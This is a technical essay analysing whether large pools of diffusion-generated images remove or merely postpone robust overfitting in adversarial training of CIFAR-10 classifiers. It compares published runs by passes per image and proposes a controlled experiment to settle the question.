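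The evidence that the peak comes after a fixed number of passes is surprisingly consistent. The best epoch moves from 91 without generated images to 171, 274 and 365 as the pool grows to 200,000, but the first three peaks all fall between 86 and 91 when measured in average passes. In the training-length experiment, the two runs without generated images peaked after 86 and 88 passes. The run with 200,000 images peaked a little earlier, at 73, but it lasted only 80 passes.

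If the pattern continued, a pool of 500,000 would reach an average of 90 passes at about epoch 990, and a pool of one million at about epoch 1,890. A pool of 20 million would need about 36,000 epochs, 15 times as many as Wang and colleagues' longest run. For a pool that large, it would not matter in practice whether the decline was removed or postponed.

The regularity rests on the only three runs with generated images that peaked before the last few epochs. Each used a single random seed, and Wang and colleagues located the best epoch with 1,024 held-out images. The number of passes is not constant when generated and original images are counted separately. By the best epoch, the three runs had made about 120, 96 and 64 passes over each generated image and 51, 82 and 110 over each original. The average may therefore look constant by coincidence.

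The larger pools also peaked at lower learning rates, which is a further complication. Wang, Li and colleagues, who treat adversarial training as a game, argue that a lower learning rate starts the overfitting by letting the network fit finer detail. A larger pool might then peak later because the network needs a lower rate to memorize more images. The two runs without generated images are evidence against this explanation. The 400-epoch run peaked when the rate was at 89 percent of its initial value, and the 800-epoch run peaked at 97 percent. If the rate alone had determined the peak, the longer run would have peaked at about epoch 172 instead of epoch 88.

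Test accuracy also usually rises as the learning rate approaches zero, so a network that never overfits should reach its best accuracy in the last few epochs. The best epoch of 395 with 500,000 images is therefore expected whether robust overfitting has been removed or only postponed. The late rise in accuracy could even hide a small decline that had already begun.

The experiment does not test the fourth premise. All runs had the same length, so a larger pool also meant fewer passes over the data, and the larger pool may protect the network for reasons unrelated to the number of passes. The WRN-28-10 may also be too small to memorize half a million attacked images, however many times it trains on them.

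### The case for removal

The opposite argument also has four premises:

1. With 500,000 or more generated images, the last checkpoint is as good as the best one.
2. With 20 million, every increase in training length up to 2,400 epochs improves the last checkpoint.
3. Repeating images many times does no harm by itself.
4. Repeating the generated images as often would be equally harmless.

The first two are measurements. The evidence for the third comes from the original images. By the same arithmetic, the networks were trained on each original 480 times in the 2,400-epoch run and about 1,250 times in the record run of Bartoldson and colleagues. If repetition alone caused robust overfitting, the 2,400-epoch run should have shown some, but its robust test accuracy did not decline.

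However, the originals made up only a fifth of each batch in the first run and an eighth in the second, and the generated images in the rest of the batch may have protected the network. According to Wang, Li and colleagues, a network overfits when it learns a false pattern from a memorized training image. If four-fifths of the batch is images the network has hardly seen, most of them contradict that pattern. The network could then memorize every original without losing robustness on new images. Reporting robust accuracy separately for original and generated training images would show whether it memorized the originals.

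The 2,400-epoch run made only 4.8 passes over each generated image, so it can't test the fourth premise. The run with 500,000 images made 28 passes over each. Training could still behave differently when the network has memorized nearly everything in the batch than when it has memorized a fifth of it.

Rebuffi and colleagues provide better evidence that a cosine schedule was not hiding the decline. They cut the learning rate abruptly and kept it low for the last third of training, which gave a decline time to appear, and none appeared with 500,000 extra photographs. But the network had again trained on the extra images relatively few times. It trained on each photograph 28 times if the plotted run lasted 400 epochs, about 9 of them after the cut, or 56 times if it lasted 800, about 19 of them after the cut. Without extra data, the network trained on each image about 133 times after the cut.

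### Reused images compared with fresh ones

A more direct approach is to train the same network twice for the same number of steps, once on a small set that it sees many times and once on images that never repeat. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, did this for ordinary training. They split the test error of a network $f_t$ after $t$ steps into two parts:

$$\text{TestError}(f_t) = \text{TestError}(f_t^{\text{iid}}) + \big[\text{TestError}(f_t) - \text{TestError}(f_t^{\text{iid}})\big]$$

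Here $f_t^{\text{iid}}$ is the same network trained with the same settings on fresh images at every step. The difference in brackets, called the bootstrap error, is the error added by reusing images.

The comparison requires millions of images from one distribution, so it used six million CIFAR-10-like images sampled from a DDPM and labelled by a classifier with 98.5 percent accuracy. One network trained for 100 epochs on 50,000 of these images, and an identical network made a single pass over five million. Both stopped training when the first network's training error fell below 1 percent. Across standard architectures and learning rates, the two networks had very similar soft error (one minus the probability assigned to the correct class) on test images. For 500 randomly chosen convolutional networks, the difference was often within 3 percent.

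Nakkiran and colleagues also varied the size of the reused set. With a larger set, the network took longer to fit its training images, and until then it stayed closer to the twin trained on fresh images. The delay was the larger effect, which suggests that more data mainly gives training more time before it stalls. After that, test performance stays roughly flat in ordinary training but falls in adversarial training, so the same delay would postpone robust overfitting.

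The analogy is limited because none of their main experiments use adversarial training. They also warn that the bootstrap error can be large when test error falls and then rises during training, as it does in robust overfitting. Reusing samples should therefore increase test error more in adversarial training than it did in their experiments.

The pool-size experiment gives a rough estimate of how much robust accuracy is lost by reusing a finite pool of images. The run with 50 million images is the closest to training on fresh images, and it ended at 64.51 percent accuracy under AutoAttack. The table compares the last checkpoints of the other runs with that figure.

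| Generated images | Passes per generated image | AutoAttack, last (%) | Shortfall from the 50-million run (points) | AutoAttack best-last gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 280 | 48.85 | 15.66 | 6.86 |
| 100,000 | 140 | 53.42 | 11.09 | 5.43 |
| 200,000 | 70 | 59.11 | 5.40 | 0.80 |
| 500,000 | 28 | 62.77 | 1.74 | −0.01 |
| 1 million | 14 | 63.50 | 1.01 | −0.15 |
| 5 million | 2.8 | 64.05 | 0.46 | 0.00 |

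Reusing images can lower accuracy even when it causes little decline late in training. With 200,000 images, the network loses only 0.80 points between its best and last checkpoints but ends 5.40 points below the run with the largest pool. A best-last gap of zero therefore doesn't mean that reused images are as good as new ones. Filtering may explain part of the shortfall, since Wang and colleagues filtered their pool of one million images but not the larger pools.

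Nakkiran and colleagues also describe a mechanism that could explain why reuse hurts when labels are uncertain. Suppose 70 percent of the images in some region of image space are cats, 30 percent are dogs, and nothing in the images separates them. A network trained on fresh images learns to predict "cat" there and is right 70 percent of the time. A network that has fitted every label in a fixed training set predicts "dog" near the memorized dogs, about 30 percent of the time, so it is right with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$.

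They make this point about ordinary classification, but adversarial training probably creates more such regions, because attacks push images towards other classes. Bartoldson and colleagues report preliminary evidence that attacks during training can change an image so much that its label no longer fits. If this mechanism causes robust overfitting, unsuitable labels do harm when the network memorizes them individually. With a stream of new images, the network can learn only how often each label occurs in a region, so the fresh-image claim would hold even though the labels are no more suitable.

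### An endless stream of new images

Suppose a diffusion model supplies new images throughout training, and the batches contain none of the original training images. The network has never seen the images in the next batch, so its robust accuracy on them before the weight update estimates its robust accuracy on new images from the same generator. Training and test accuracy then differ only because of noise and the difference between generated and real images, so robust overfitting cannot occur on the generator's own distribution.

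Robust accuracy on real photographs could still fall for other reasons. The network might first learn what generated and real images have in common and later learn the generator's errors. Training also minimizes a loss rather than the error rate, so a falling loss doesn't guarantee rising accuracy.

More data can also hurt a robust model in theory. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) studies linear regression and simple classification models with Gaussian or Bernoulli data. In some of these cases, the robust model's test loss rises as the training set grows. In regression, more data raises the loss when the perturbation limit is large and lowers it when the limit is small. The result is about training set size, but when images never repeat, training for longer also means training on more data. The paper does not show that a deep network on CIFAR-10 behaves this way, and the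 available measurements suggest that it doesn't.

The best measurements are the scaling-law runs of Bartoldson and colleagues, in which the fitted test loss keeps falling as the number of images from a good generator grows. A few images repeated in those runs. In a run on five million images, rounding in the batch size could repeat about 120,000 of them at the end. Interrupted jobs also restarted with a new random order, which repeated some earlier images. Bartoldson and colleagues found no notable difference between such a run and one that avoided these repeats. But they do not report best-last gaps, so their evidence for the fresh-image claim is that longer runs end better, not accuracy curves within a run.

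Wang and colleagues' largest pools approximate this case less closely than the average number of passes suggests. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, Wang's group drew images with replacement, so some images could repeat before others had appeared. In a 400-epoch run, about 28 percent of draws from the pool of 20 million images would then be repeats, and about 13 percent of draws from the pool of 50 million.

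### A generator that copies its training set

Suppose the generator can only return exact copies of the 50,000 originals, so a pool of one million contains about 20 copies of each. A 400-epoch run at a ratio of 0.3 still makes 14 passes over the pool, but the network trains on each photograph 280 times as a copy and 120 times as an original. That total of 400 is the same as in the run without generated images, so the nine-point decline should return in full.

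The number of passes is therefore informative only if the generated images differ from the originals and from each other. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini et al., 2023) showed that diffusion models can reproduce some of their training images almost exactly, so copying is a realistic concern. But a little copying would hardly matter. If 2 percent of the pool were copies, the network would see each original about 6 more times over the run, in addition to the 120.

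The results of Wang and colleagues also limit how much copying there can have been. Their last checkpoint gained 3.66 points when the pool grew from 200,000 to 500,000 images. This enlargement would have had little effect if the generator could produce only 200,000 essentially different images, so its effective variety must be well above that number. The smaller gains beyond 500,000 could reflect a limit on the generator's variety as well as the other limits on the classifier.

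Low variety might also explain why the BigGAN and VDVAE pools of Rebuffi and colleagues did not stop the decline. If many images in these pools were nearly interchangeable, a network may have needed fewer passes to fit them, and the number of passes over a pool would underestimate how often the network saw the same content.

### A much larger classifier

If a network avoids robust overfitting because it is too small to memorize the pool, a larger network could still overfit. Generated data would then remove robust overfitting only for networks up to a certain size.

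The WRN-28-10 has about 720 parameters for each of the 50,000 original images. Adding 500,000 generated images reduces this to about 65 per distinct image, while the WRN-70-16 has about 485 on the same data. With one million generated images, a network would need about 760 million parameters to have 720 per image, more than twice as many as the largest network Bartoldson and colleagues used to fit their scaling laws. Parameters per image are only a crude measure of a network's ability to memorize, but they suggest that the WRN-70-16 should overfit a reused pool sooner than the WRN-28-10 does.

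Rice and colleagues found no such effect on the 50,000 original images, where doubling the width of a WRN-28-10 narrowed the gap between the best and last checkpoints from 8.2 to 7.0 points. But both networks were probably large enough to memorize the training set. Network size should matter most when the larger network can memorize the training pool and the smaller one can't.

The scaling laws of Bartoldson and colleagues do not cover a large network that sees a small pool of images many times. Bartoldson and colleagues adapted one of their formulas from a language-model formula in which a larger network overfits sooner when data is scarce. In their version, the benefit of extra images depends on image quality, and network size no longer affects when overfitting begins. The formula fits runs in which images hardly repeat.

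### Published runs with heavy reuse

To test the reuse claim, a run would need a pool of at least 500,000 images, as many passes as cause a decline with smaller pools, and results for both the best and the last checkpoint. With 200,000 generated images, 70 passes caused a small decline. No published run meets all three conditions, and the closest ones miss them in different ways.

| Run | Extra images | Passes per extra image | Reported result |
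|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 500,000 photographs | 28 or 56 | Curve without a decline |
| Wang and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 400 epochs | 500,000 | 28 | PGD-40 best-last gap of 0.16 |
| Wang and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 800 epochs | 1 million | 28 | 63.96% under AutoAttack, one checkpoint |
| Wang and colleagues, SVHN, 800 epochs | 1 million | 47 | 61.85% under AutoAttack, one checkpoint |
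| Wang and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 1,600 epochs | 5 million | 13 | 66.34% under AutoAttack, one checkpoint |

The numbers of passes are again calculated from the reported settings. The SVHN figure assumes that an epoch is 73,257 images, the size of the SVHN training set.

With one million images on CIFAR-10, doubling the length of training raised accuracy from 63.35 to 63.96 percent, although the batch size also doubled. Wang and colleagues stop early by default, so accuracy could have declined after the best checkpoint without affecting the reported figure. Their SVHN run is the most interesting because it makes the most passes over its training data, and Rice and colleagues had found robust overfitting on SVHN too. If anyone has kept the run's last checkpoint, testing it would require no further training.

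A limited search found no run from 2025 or 2026 that meets all three conditions. Huang and colleagues train on the pools that Wang and colleagues released but do not test heavy reuse.

### An experiment that would decide it

A decisive experiment would vary the pool size while holding fixed the number of passes over each generated image. At a ratio of 0.3, the existing 400-epoch run with 200,000 images makes 70 passes, as would a 1,000-epoch run with 500,000 images and a 2,000-epoch run with one million. If the cosine schedule stretches to the length of each run, all three have the same learning rate after any given number of passes. This removes the main confound in the pool-size experiment.

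If the number of passes alone determines the decline, both new runs should lose about as much as the existing one, 1.37 points under PGD-40 and 0.80 under AutoAttack. If a larger pool removes the decline, both losses should be close to zero. If only the run with 500,000 images declines, pool size matters as well as the number of passes, perhaps because the network can't memorize the larger pool.

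A gap of 0.80 points is larger than the noise, but not by much, since runs that show no decline have gaps of up to 0.29 points. Repeating each run with several random seeds would help. Doubling the two runs to 2,000 and 4,000 epochs would help more, because each would then make 140 passes, and the run with 100,000 images lost about five points by 140 passes.

The experiment needs to control for how often the network sees each original image. At a ratio of 0.3, it would see each one 300 times in the 1,000-epoch run and 600 times in the 2,000-epoch run, compared with 120 times in the existing 400-epoch run. Training on generated images alone would remove this difference. Runs of 400, 1,000 and 2,000 epochs on pools of 200,000, 500,000 and one million images would then each make exactly 100 passes over their pool, although the 400-epoch run would have to be repeated without originals.

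Another control would use fresh images, as in the comparison by Nakkiran and colleagues. The 1,000-epoch run draws 35 million generated images, so the existing pool of 50 million can supply it without repeating any. The 2,000-epoch run draws 70 million and would need about 20 million more. Generating these would take about 44 hours on four A100 GPUs at the speed Wang and colleagues report.

Experiments should also vary weight averaging and label smoothing, since either could hide or reduce a decline. Researchers can test the effect of averaging without additional training by saving both the latest and the averaged weights from the same run. Testing label smoothing requires a second run with a smoothing factor of 0 instead of 0.1.

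Researchers should also track robust accuracy throughout training on three samples: images from the generated pool, original training images, and new images from the same generator. If accuracy on the pool rises further above accuracy on the new images, the network has begun to memorize the pool. This could give a warning before accuracy on real test images falls.

Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.45 minutes per epoch on four A100s with a batch size of 2,048. At that speed, the two runs at 70 passes, with and without smoothing, would take about 345 hours, or two weeks, not counting the controls, repeated seeds or longer runs.
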